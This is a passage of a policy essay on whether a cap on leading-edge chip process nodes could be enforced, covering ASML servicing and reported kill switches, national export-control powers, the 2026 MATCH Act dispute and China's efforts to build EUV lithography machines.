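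Intel relies more on High-NA, but 18A can do without it. ASML says Intel uses High-NA for 18A to increase output and gather data for later nodes. Intel's next node, 14A, is supposed to use High-NA starting in 2027 or 2028. Intel already has at least two High-NA machines in Oregon. At 175 wafers an hour and 70% running time, one machine makes about 89,000 exposures a month. If 14A used High-NA for four layers, a single machine could serve 22,000 wafers a month, enough for a small production line. Intel could probably also use multi-patterning with standard EUV instead, as TSMC plans to.

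Samsung has ordered about 20 more EUV machines, but its main problem at "2 nm" is yield. Raising yield from 55% to 80% would give Samsung 45% more working chips from the machines it has.

### What a working machine needs from ASML

An EUV machine wears out as it runs. Its light source hits more than four billion tin droplets a day, and some of the tin ends up on the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace that mirror regularly. Other parts drift out of adjustment as they heat up and age.

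ASML's *Customer support* describes a staff of around 10,000 who look after its machines around the clock. The company keeps spare parts near its customers and meets more than 99% of requests for them within 24 hours. Fabs therefore have little reason to keep large stocks of their own, and without them they would be vulnerable if deliveries stopped.

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of an EUV engineer in Chandler, Arizona. First-line engineers work on the machine in the fab, while second-line engineers study its data remotely and plan the repair. Each second-line engineer specialises in a few modules, such as the stages that position the wafer and the mask. The team solves about 95% of problems locally and takes the rest to ASML's regional network. These engineers work for ASML, so we can't infer from the 95% how a fab would cope alone. ASML uses AI to predict failures and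 diagnose faults, but says EUV machines still depend heavily on human expertise.

Fabs also rely on ASML's software to help control a machine with more than 100,000 sensors and moving or adjustable parts. A fab could keep running the last version it received, but without new calibration and parts, layers would gradually line up less well, and yield would probably start falling before the machine stopped.

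Large customers can do some of this work. ASML trains their engineers at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and Bangkok Post reports that TSMC and some other customers do routine maintenance under joint service contracts. TSMC could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but it couldn't make a replacement Zeiss mirror.

### How fast production falls when support ends

The most dramatic case is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company that had spent $6 billion on a memory chip plant. In late October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American exports to Jinhua, and a few days later the Justice Department announced charges that it had stolen technology from the American memory maker Micron. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that Applied Materials staff left on the day of the ban, KLA and Lam Research recalled their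 engineers, and ASML's people were gone within days, leaving a second production line unfinished. Jinhua had a pilot line making 5,000 wafers a month and was a few months from full production of 60,000.

Jinhua stopped expanding at once but kept its pilot line running. A month later it still planned to continue production, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA was still shipping equipment to it. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production was due to stop by March 2019 because imported materials were running out. By then Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which had brought home more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent.

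The halt was planned for about five months after the ban, but that interval is a poor measure of dependence on servicing, because Jinhua lost new tools, materials, engineers and its source of technology at the same time and had never reached volume production. The plant still had some value afterward. Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help it restart.

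YMTC already had working fabs when American controls hit it in 2022, and it lasted much longer. The big American toolmakers stopped selling it new tools and servicing its advanced lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties* reported that YMTC looked for Chinese firms to copy the parts that wear out, including the chucks that hold wafers in place inside Lam's machines. YMTC kept producing, but one later chip, made with Chinese tools, had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* attributes most of that reduction to lower yields, though YMTC denied that the yield of any particular equipment was the reason.

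Neither company had EUV machines, which are harder to maintain than etching tools and have no Chinese substitute. No EUV fab has ever lost ASML's support, so the evidence about EUV fabs is mostly testimony. Anonymous sources quoted by Bangkok Post said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but didn't say how many days or months that would take. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US congressional report on sales of chipmaking tools to China, makes the weaker claim that fabs can't keep their production lines commercially competitive without toolmakers' continuing support.

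Those two claims differ a lot in practice. If 20% of the working machines broke down each month and the fab couldn't repair them, half the fleet would be gone in about three months. At 5% a month, it would take more than a year. I guess TSMC would be closer to the 5% rate at first, because it has trained staff and many machines to strip for parts.

### Whether ASML can switch machines off

PauseAI writes that EUV machines have remote kill switches and that, in some important ways, "the Pause button is already built". The public evidence for remote kill switches is thin. It comes mainly from a May 2024 story carried by Bangkok Post, in which two anonymous sources said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The sources described the shut-off as part of ASML's regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade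 ministry declined to comment.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He did not mention a shutdown switch, and a fab cut off from foreign parts and materials would stop even without one.

ASML says its engineers study machine data remotely, but this does not show that they can stop a machine remotely, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a shut-off. It is also unknown whether ASML could reverse a shut-off without sending engineers, or whether one would work after a fab had disconnected its machines from outside networks. A fab that expected to break a cap would have good reason to disconnect them first.

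Even a reliable off switch would be more useful for responding to an invasion than for enforcing a node cap, because it would stop a machine completely, including its work on chips that the cap allows.

### Support on condition of staying at a permitted node

Withdrawing all support has the same drawback. Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so cutting off TSMC for starting A14 would also threaten the supply of phone, laptop and AI chips made on its permitted processes. Governments might do that in a war, but TSMC could reasonably doubt that they would do it over a 23% gain in density.

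A cap needs support that continues as long as the fab stays at the permitted node. The closest real example is ASML's servicing of its older immersion DUV machines in China. ASML can maintain them, but according to Fudzilla it is not allowed to improve their overlay accuracy or raise their throughput by more than 1%. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict servicing further.

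Chinese fabs have found ways around the condition. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports that they buy wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on the second-hand market and hire independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to install them. Some of the parts come from machines dismantled abroad. Repairs are also hard to tell from upgrades, since a new stage may work better than the worn one it replaces.

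An EUV fleet would be easier to control in one respect, because far fewer used parts are in circulation. But a node cap limits what a fab prints with a machine, whereas the Chinese condition limits how well the machine performs. TSMC's A13, for example, has features about 3% smaller than A14's in each direction, and TSMC can make that change with new masks and adjusted recipes. An ASML engineer replacing a part might not notice it. ASML also says it can't access its customers' proprietary data, so to enforce a cap it would need either new powers or someone else's findings.

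Some people who want slower AI development have suggested that the European Union let ASML service only those fabs whose chips go exclusively to AI companies that follow certain rules. TSMC would then have to answer for companies it doesn't sell to directly, since it makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to AI developers. Restricting service works better for a node cap, because a fab controls its own process. But the Dutch government, not the EU, currently decides on ASML's export licences.

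Such a rule would be more believable if the penalties came in steps. Governments could first stop upgrades, then refuse new machines, then withhold parts from the building where the breach took place. TSMC might move parts between its sites, but each step would still hurt it without halting the world's chip supply. Someone would still have to establish that a breach had occurred, which is best done inside the fab.

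### Regulating the fabs themselves

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run leading-edge fabs, and their plants are enormous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, and that a production halt is feasible because there are so few existing fabs. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be considerable here.

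They also compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include export controls on fab equipment and limits on chip production, and three others include fab inspections. None combines the two approaches, although a limit on what fabs make is hard to enforce without inspectors.

Checking a working fab is harder than confirming that a fab has shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the technology for detecting new fabs and verifying shutdowns as highly ready, since much of the checking can be done with satellites and electricity monitoring. It rates inspections of operating fabs as needing significant effort. A moratorium on all new AI chips could rely largely on the easier methods. Under a node cap, the fabs would stay open, and satellite images would not show whether a fab was making A14 or N2 chips.

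A regulator could require a licence for any design kit that allowed denser circuits than the cap. A design kit is the set of rules and models that a fab gives customers so they can design circuits for its process. It contains the smallest permitted pitches and the standard cells, which are most of what the regulator needs to calculate density. The regulator could not approve every change to a fab's recipes, because fabs adjust them constantly to improve yield, but it could take wafers from the line to check that the fab kept to its declared kits.

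This would give much earlier warning than cutting open finished chips. TSMC announced A14 in 2025 for production in 2028. In one programme for car chips, customers began designing in 2023 for a process that entered production in 2026 (TSMC, 2026). Intel designs many of its own products and could keep a kit in-house, so the licence would have to cover internal kits too.

Process research is harder to supervise because it needs so little equipment. A programme that ran 1,000 test wafers a month with 25 EUV exposures each would use less than a quarter of one modern machine's time, so refusing deliveries could not stop it. Inspectors could examine the masks, since a fab can't print a new pattern without one, but they would also need to see the finished test wafers, because multi-patterning produces lines finer than those on any single mask. TSMC would worry that inspectors might pass its methods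 to Intel or Samsung.

Research that companies have already done is another problem, because neither a cap nor inspections would erase what their engineers know. TSMC said in April 2026 that A16 would be ready for production that year and that volume depended on customers. If a cap at N2 took effect in 2027, TSMC would have the next process ready and could start it soon after the cap ended or broke down. An inspection system could detect such a restart.

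ASML has the most power over new entrants. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, received its first EUV machine in late 2024 and made prototype "2 nm" transistors in 2025. It aims to start volume production in 2027. A fab making 25,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV exposures per wafer needs about five modern machines, so withholding even a few would keep it from growing. However, a cap at N2 would not necessarily forbid Rapidus's first process. If Rapidus received the machines, inspectors would have to monitor it too.

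Until about 2030, a cap on the leading edge would therefore have to work mainly through rules inside the fabs. ASML could keep newcomers small, slow the growth of existing fleets and penalize breaches, and refusing to sell High-NA machines might limit chipmakers in the 2030s. But only rules inside the fabs could stop TSMC from making A14 on machines it already owns. The fourth premise holds if the governments with authority over TSMC, Samsung and Intel are willing to license and inspect their own most valuable chipmakers.

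## Which governments control the supply and whether they would act together

TSMC, Samsung and Intel answer to three different governments, and their suppliers answer to several more. A cap therefore needs either all these governments to agree or one government strong enough to force the rest. The governments have worked together since 2019 to keep the best chipmaking tools out of China, which is the best available evidence of how they would handle a cap.

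### What each government can forbid

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. EU law also lets member states add their own controls, as the Netherlands has done for immersion machines. These powers are weaker over sales to the United States and Japan and within the EU. A standing EU authorisation lets companies ship most listed goods to those two countries without individual licences, and deliveries within the EU do not count as exports. Intel runs EUV machines in Ireland, so a Dutch government that wanted to limit Intel's access to them would probably need a new law.

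American export law has the widest reach. The Commerce Department can control American goods anywhere in the world and, under two rules, foreign goods as well. The first rule normally covers a foreign machine if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value, and the department can lower that threshold. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. ASML's scanners depend on Cymer's light source, and leading-edge wafers pass through machines from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA, so American rules can cover both the scanners and the chips.

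In May 2020 the US Commerce Department applied its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. No other government has shown that kind of control over a foreign chipmaker. But the rule covers goods going to foreign buyers, so it doesn't apply to chips that an American company imports or to anything Intel makes and sells in the United States. The department could refuse TSMC the American tools it needs for its A14 process, but stopping Intel's 14A process would probably take an act of Congress.

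Germany makes the mirrors and the drive laser, but its legal power to withhold them is limited. Zeiss ships its optics to ASML in the Netherlands, within the EU's single market. EU rules let a government require a licence for such a shipment only if the goods will leave the EU without further processing, and ASML first builds the mirrors into scanners. To restrict the shipments, Germany would have to claim that its essential security interests were at stake, and the European Commission could challenge that claim in court.

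Japan controls chipmaking exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and in July 2023 it added 23 kinds of equipment to the list. Its strongest leverage may be photoresist, which usually degrades within a year or so in storage, so fabs can't stockpile it for long. If every Japanese supplier stopped shipping resist, EUV lines would be disrupted much sooner than if ASML stopped delivering new scanners.

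Taiwan already has something close to a node cap, but only for fabs abroad. The government reviews TSMC's foreign investments and has long kept its overseas fabs at least one generation behind those at home. South Korea requires companies to get approval before transferring advanced chip processes to other countries. Neither policy limits how advanced the processes used at home may become.

These governments wrote their export laws to stop technology from leaving the country. A cap would require them to stop domestic companies from improving that technology, and none of them has an obvious existing power to do so.

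### Stopping a node and restarting one

The table shows what each government could do by itself under a freeze at the level of TSMC's N2. It includes China because most proposals for an international agreement do.

| Government | Could it stop node progress alone? | Could it alone undo a freeze the others wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably, with a new law for Intel and a ban on tools and servicing for TSMC and Samsung | Yes; Intel already has EUV machines and a next node in development |
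| Taiwan | No; it could stop the leader, but Samsung and Intel would carry on | Yes, unless suppliers cut TSMC off |
| South Korea | No | Yes, but more slowly, because of Samsung's low yields |
| Netherlands | Not before the 2030s by refusing new machines; sooner by ending service | No; ASML needs American light sources and German mirrors |
| Germany | As for the Netherlands, once ASML's stock of optics ran out | No |
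| Japan | Possibly, by withholding resist, though that would also stop permitted chips | Not soon; Rapidus is still working on its first "2 nm" process |
| China | No | Not without EUV machines |

An EUV machine needs parts from the United States, the Netherlands and Germany, so any one of these governments can stop production of new machines, and none can restart it alone. Stopping fabs from moving to newer nodes needs Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to agree, because customers can switch between chipmakers. If Taiwan held TSMC at N2 while South Korea let Samsung continue, customers who wanted the next node would go to Samsung.

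Even if all three governments signed, a freeze would be fragile, because each would also have to stay in the agreement. If each has a 90% chance of remaining in any given year, the chance that all three are still there after five years is 0.9^15, or 21%. If the annual figure is 98%, it rises to 74%. These figures assume the governments decide independently, but in practice one departure would give the other two a strong reason to leave.

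The United States is the only government marked as a likely yes in both columns. It has much of the power needed to impose a cap on others, and no cap can last without its support.

### Denial from 2019 to 2024

The longest-lasting cooperation concerns EUV. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send China's SMIC an EUV machine it had ordered. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019. Successive Dutch governments have refused to allow such sales for seven years.

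This restraint cost unusually little, though, because ASML had no Chinese EUV business to lose and plenty of other customers. ASML already sold many immersion machines in China, so restricting those put existing sales at risk.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales by its own toolmakers to advanced Chinese fabs, without waiting for its allies. In January 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an unpublished understanding that Japan and the Netherlands would follow. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. The Dutch rules covered ASML's better immersion machines but left out two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which fabs can also use for 7 nm chips. The United States restricted those models for some Chinese fabs under its own rules in October 2023, and the Netherlands took over the licensing only in September 2024.

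Chinese fabs therefore had almost two years between the first American restrictions and the last of these Dutch ones, and ASML's sales show how they used that time.

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2026, expected | about €9 billion | 20% |

The timing suggests that the warning helped China prepare, though not all of the increase was stockpiling. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill faster when other customers postponed theirs. NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* cites a congressional estimate that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, equal to 39% of the main suppliers' revenue.

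Announcing a cap in advance would give chipmakers an incentive to start new nodes before it took effect. If governments said that no new node could start after the following year, TSMC would have a strong reason to get A16 into volume production before the deadline, and Samsung and Intel would have the same reason to rush their own next nodes. Governments could prevent this by applying the cap from the day they announced it, but the Dutch, Japanese and American governments needed many months to turn a much smaller agreement into regulations.

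### The MATCH Act

The controls still differed by country after 2024. American companies are barred from servicing their tools in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to service theirs. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, servicing in China provides up to a quarter of some companies' income. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, complains that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. By 2026, many members of Congress thought the allies had had enough time to match the American controls.

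Their answer was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced on 2 April. The original text set a timetable that would start when the bill became law:

- Within 60 days, American agencies would list the tools that China cannot make in volume at the market leader's level, and the Chinese facilities to which the bill applies.
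- Within 90 days, they would brief Congress on their talks with allies and on what incentives they could offer.
- Within 150 days, they would either certify that every allied supplier country had matched American controls or name those that hadn't.
- For the countries they named, they would then impose American controls directly. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

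At the expected 2026 rate, ASML's sales to China would total about €3.7 billion over 150 days and about €5.9 billion over 240 days. Some of those sales would be of equipment the bill doesn't cover, but the timetable gives Chinese buyers another chance to stock up. The drafters knew this, so an extension would require a report on what the agencies had done to prevent stockpiling.

The bill's original version would have restricted all immersion DUV machines sold to China, regardless of their overlay accuracy, along with several kinds of etching and deposition tools. Present rules restrict only part of ASML's immersion exports, through licences (Van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The bill would also have barred servicing at China's advanced fabs, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. It claimed American jurisdiction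 over foreign goods with any amount of controlled American content, and over goods containing chips that were presumably made with American technology. That could cover almost any modern machine with electronics.

The bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, says plants controlled by American and allied companies could continue doing business there. The exemption protects Samsung and SK hynix, so South Korea has less reason than the Netherlands to oppose the bill. The controls would expire after five years.

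The industry's reaction changed the text within two weeks. On 16 April, Freifeld reported for Reuters that a new draft dropped many restrictions, including the countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The draft kept the ban on immersion machines for all of China. Foreign companies would need American licences to service tools in the affected fabs, but officials would no longer have to presume that they should refuse them.

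According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8. On the same day it voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill on coordinating chip supply chains with other countries, which suggests that more members support consulting allies than overruling them.

In July, senators put the MATCH Act into their version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two bills about AI chips would accompany it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China objected at once (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House advanced its own defense bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In August, three conservative groups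 asked House leaders to keep the chip measures in the final version (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

Since spring, the Dutch government had opposed the MATCH Act, a US bill to tighten exports of chipmaking equipment to China, arguing that each country should decide its own export controls. In November, members of the Dutch parliament from several sides backed the government, and some called for European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML called the bill a bad idea and argued that it would speed up China's own toolmaking. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

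Jetten then sought support in Europe, calling the bill "extremely unwise" at a meeting with President Macron in Paris. The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that the bill could damage the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Trade ministers from EU member states had also complained, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should negotiate export controls rather than have them imposed. By 5 December Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

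Even so, on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three chip measures into the final defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that called this a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The negotiated version kept the 150 days and the softer servicing rule, under which ASML would need American permission. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress had not yet voted but expected to do so before its year-end recess. The House committee's 36 to 8 vote was therefore still the best measure of support for the bill itself.

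The episode is mixed evidence about cooperation. The Dutch politicians who objected to the bill complained that Congress wanted to decide for them, at ASML's expense, but they did not propose selling EUV machines to China, so the core of the earlier agreement held. The American side was also divided. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration had not substantively tightened the controls on chips and tools and had considered loosening them. According to foreign press reports compiled by 葉, a senior European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

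### Why a cap costs more than denial

Denying China chipmaking tools puts the main loss on a rival. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast defended the MATCH Act by saying that China probably couldn't make its own chips for years without these tools. CNAS argued that the bill would help maintain America's lead in computing power for AI. A node cap would require the same politicians to stop that lead from growing by restraining Intel.

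China will probably provide about a fifth of ASML's 2026 sales, or €9 billion, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion is at risk. JPMorgan's estimate is lower: the MATCH Act could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. A cap that ended all EUV sales would remove about a third of ASML's 2026 sales. If a possible 10% loss can bring a Dutch prime minister, parliament and the EU into the argument, a loss of a third would presumably meet much greater resistance.

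A cap inside the fabs would spare ASML part of that loss, because chipmakers would still buy machines to make more chips at the permitted node. The cost would fall mostly on TSMC, whose customers pay for a process that competitors can't match. A freeze would give Samsung and Intel time to catch up. Taiwan also has a security reason to object, since many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on TSMC gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

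Samsung and Intel might see some benefit from a cap. They and TSMC each spend heavily to develop new nodes, largely because the other two do. If a cap stopped all three at once, they could save that money, and with customers already short of chips, they could probably keep their prices up for some time. Governments that want more competition with TSMC might like this. But each company would earn still more by breaking the cap while the others kept it, so a cap would still need inspectors.

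Someone who thinks a cap is feasible could answer that the allies quarrel over denial because it benefits them so unequally. The United States gets the strategic benefit and writes the rules, the Netherlands loses exports, and American toolmakers complain that Dutch and Japanese competitors take the business they had to give up. A cap that they all negotiated would treat every fab alike and would not require one country to overrule another.

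The reply is right about sovereignty, since much of the Dutch complaint would disappear if the Netherlands had helped to write the agreement. It is weaker on money, because the same rules would cost some countries and companies more than others. TSMC would lose its lead, and Intel would gain a chance to catch up. South Korea would keep a large memory business that a cap on logic density might not affect. Governments could compensate the losers, but they would have to agree on how much to pay for lost profits from nodes that nobody had yet built.

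The chip industry has one useful precedent for a government restraining its own producers for the sake of an alliance. In 1986 Japan, under American pressure, agreed to stop its companies from selling memory chips below cost, and its trade ministry then told them to reduce output. In 1987 the United States still imposed tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because it thought Japan wasn't keeping its promises. Memory chip prices rose, and Samsung, which was outside the agreement, used the opportunity to expand.

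### Whether China would accept a freeze

China is behind in chips, so it may have more to gain from a freeze than the leaders do, which could give it good reason to agree to one. A cap at N2 would prevent the 30% gain in logic density that TSMC expects by 2029, while SMIC could keep improving its process until it reached the limit.

Official Chinese statements don't show how China would respond to an offer that also bound Intel and TSMC. A Chinese embassy spokesman told Reuters that China opposed American efforts to coerce others into a "technological blockade", but he was responding to efforts to deny China technology. American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI in 2026, according to ChinaTalk, so someone could at least make the offer.

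If the allies stopped at N2 but kept refusing to sell EUV machines to China, the treaty would formalize China's technological disadvantage for as long as it lasted. In return for signing, China would probably ask for machines good enough to reach the cap. The United States would then have to approve sales that it has worked to prevent since 2019, and trust China not to use the same machines for a denser process later.

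The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a historical parallel. Japan accepted a battleship fleet 60% as large as the American or British one, and all three countries stopped building new battleships for years. Japan could not have won an unrestricted race against American shipyards, but it resented the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The treaty shows that leading powers can agree to limit their own most advanced weapons, and that a weaker power may sign and then leave once it feels strong enough.

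A treaty that included China would also have to deal with Taiwan's status. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state, but no cap could work without inspecting TSMC's fabs there. Nuclear inspections offer a model. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's inspectors have worked there for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover fabs, if China tolerated it and TSMC trusted the inspectors with details of its manufacturing processes.

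### Pressure on a small state

The United States might be able to impose a cap even if its allies were reluctant. If the Netherlands refused, the Commerce Department could threaten to withhold Cymer's light sources and other American technology from ASML. ChinaTalk lists fines and asset seizures among the penalties for breaking the foreign direct product rule. It also argues that the allies have accepted American extraterritorial rules when the rules helped stop smuggling. It thinks they would be unlikely to break with Washington over chip tools, since they have put up with much worse disputes.

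European law gives ASML limited protection. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but Total and many others left Iran anyway because they depended on American banks and customers. ASML depends on American technology at least as heavily. But the United States also needs ASML. If Commerce cut off the light sources, neither Intel nor the TSMC fabs that make Nvidia's chips would get new EUV machines. That would be a lot to give up just to change ASML's policy in China. The threat would be more credible under a cap, because the United States would already have decided to accept fewer new machines.

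Allies sometimes resist US export controls successfully. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to fail that way, because Congress is acting after years of negotiation and because less is at stake for Europe. European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. By the same reasoning, a cap on process nodes looks more like the pipeline case, because TSMC is far more important to Taiwan than sales to China are to the Netherlands.

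Yet in 1988 the United States forced Taiwan to end a secret nuclear weapons programme and shut down a research reactor that could make plutonium. Taiwan complied because it relied on American protection, as it still does. The United States was denying Taiwan a capability that it kept for itself. If it now demanded that TSMC stop at N2 while Intel went on to 14A, Taiwan would reasonably see the demand as an attempt to take its chip industry.

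China can put pressure on small states too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. If the Netherlands joined an American cap without China's consent, it could expect similar pressure.

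American pressure could therefore bring most of the allies into a cap, if the United States were willing to apply it to Intel first. Nothing in the MATCH Act's history suggests that it is. Congress has spent 2026 trying to widen America's lead, and the White House has resisted mainly by arguing for more sales. The fifth premise is false under present policy, and could become true only if American leaders came to fear the next generation of AI more than losing ground to China.

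## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

If governments agreed on a cap, their control would last only until someone outside the agreement could build lithography machines. China has been trying harder than any other country to build them, and self-sufficiency in chips is one of Xi Jinping's highest priorities.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Most public knowledge of China's EUV programme comes from a Reuters investigation of December 2025, Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. It reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team had tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, then built the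 prototype many times larger to get more power.

Potkin's sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, some of whom worked on it under false names. China began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The team took parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble pieces of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component earns a bonus.

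The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The report relies on a few anonymous sources, and nobody has published a photograph or a measurement of the machine. Asia Times pointed out that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the story but did not deny that the laboratory existed. The account is probably broadly right. But a machine built from salvaged parts shows only that China can assemble one, and salvage can't supply enough parts for dozens of machines a year.

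There has been little news of the prototype since. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) listed the machine's first exposed wafer as a future milestone. That would mean the project is less advanced than Reuters implied, since a machine can expose many wafers before any of them yields a working chip.

### What separates the prototype from a production machine

American researchers had an EUV lithography system with a laser-driven plasma source in the early 1990s, according to VerWey, but a fab needs far more light than a laboratory does. Three Chinese groups have published figures on their progress.

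In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up from a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of the source's components are Chinese and that the company expects to take another three to five years to commercialise it. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver close to 600.

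The power of the light source can be used to estimate roughly how many wafers a machine could process. If a 600-watt source lets a machine process 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. With a 15-watt source, exposure would take 40 times as long. Assuming exposure accounts for between half and all of the 16 seconds, the machine would process 5 to 11 wafers an hour at 15 watts and 37 to 63 at 100 watts. Both estimates assume mirrors as good as Zeiss's, and worse mirrors would lower them.

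The Harbin figure is more impressive, but the group's method may be limited. It vaporises tin with a laser and then passes a high-voltage current through the vapour. Some analysts told Asia Times that such sources are hard to scale up, and that companies usually use them to inspect masks and test photoresist. China also needs equipment for those jobs.

The third group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, reports a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, meaning that share of the laser's energy comes out as usable EUV light. Commercial use needs 5.5%, and the group thinks 6% is possible in theory. A commercial machine would also need a laser with higher average power. The laser in the experiment, which Asia Times compares to one for removing tattoos, fired pulses of up to 600 millijoules. Firing pulses of that size at the rate of ASML's machines, 50,000 a second, would require an average of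 30 kilowatts.

The mirrors look like the hardest part. Potkin's sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders could not get optics like Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which got the machine working, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

Much less is public about overlay, the alignment between layers. The only useful clue comes from DUV, an older technology. In December 2025 SMEE, China's longest-established lithography company, won a government contract for a DUV machine with an overlay of 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion machines.

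A finished machine would also need masks and resist. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI developments, says Chinese firms have barely begun researching EUV resist. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the resist even for DUV. A Chinese machine that depended on Japanese resist would still be vulnerable to a Japanese export ban.

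| Requirement | Public evidence from China | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | Several groups produce it | Yes |
| Source power | 15 W and about 100 W, against ASML's 600 W | No |
| Mirrors | Light passes through the prototype's optics, which need more work | No |
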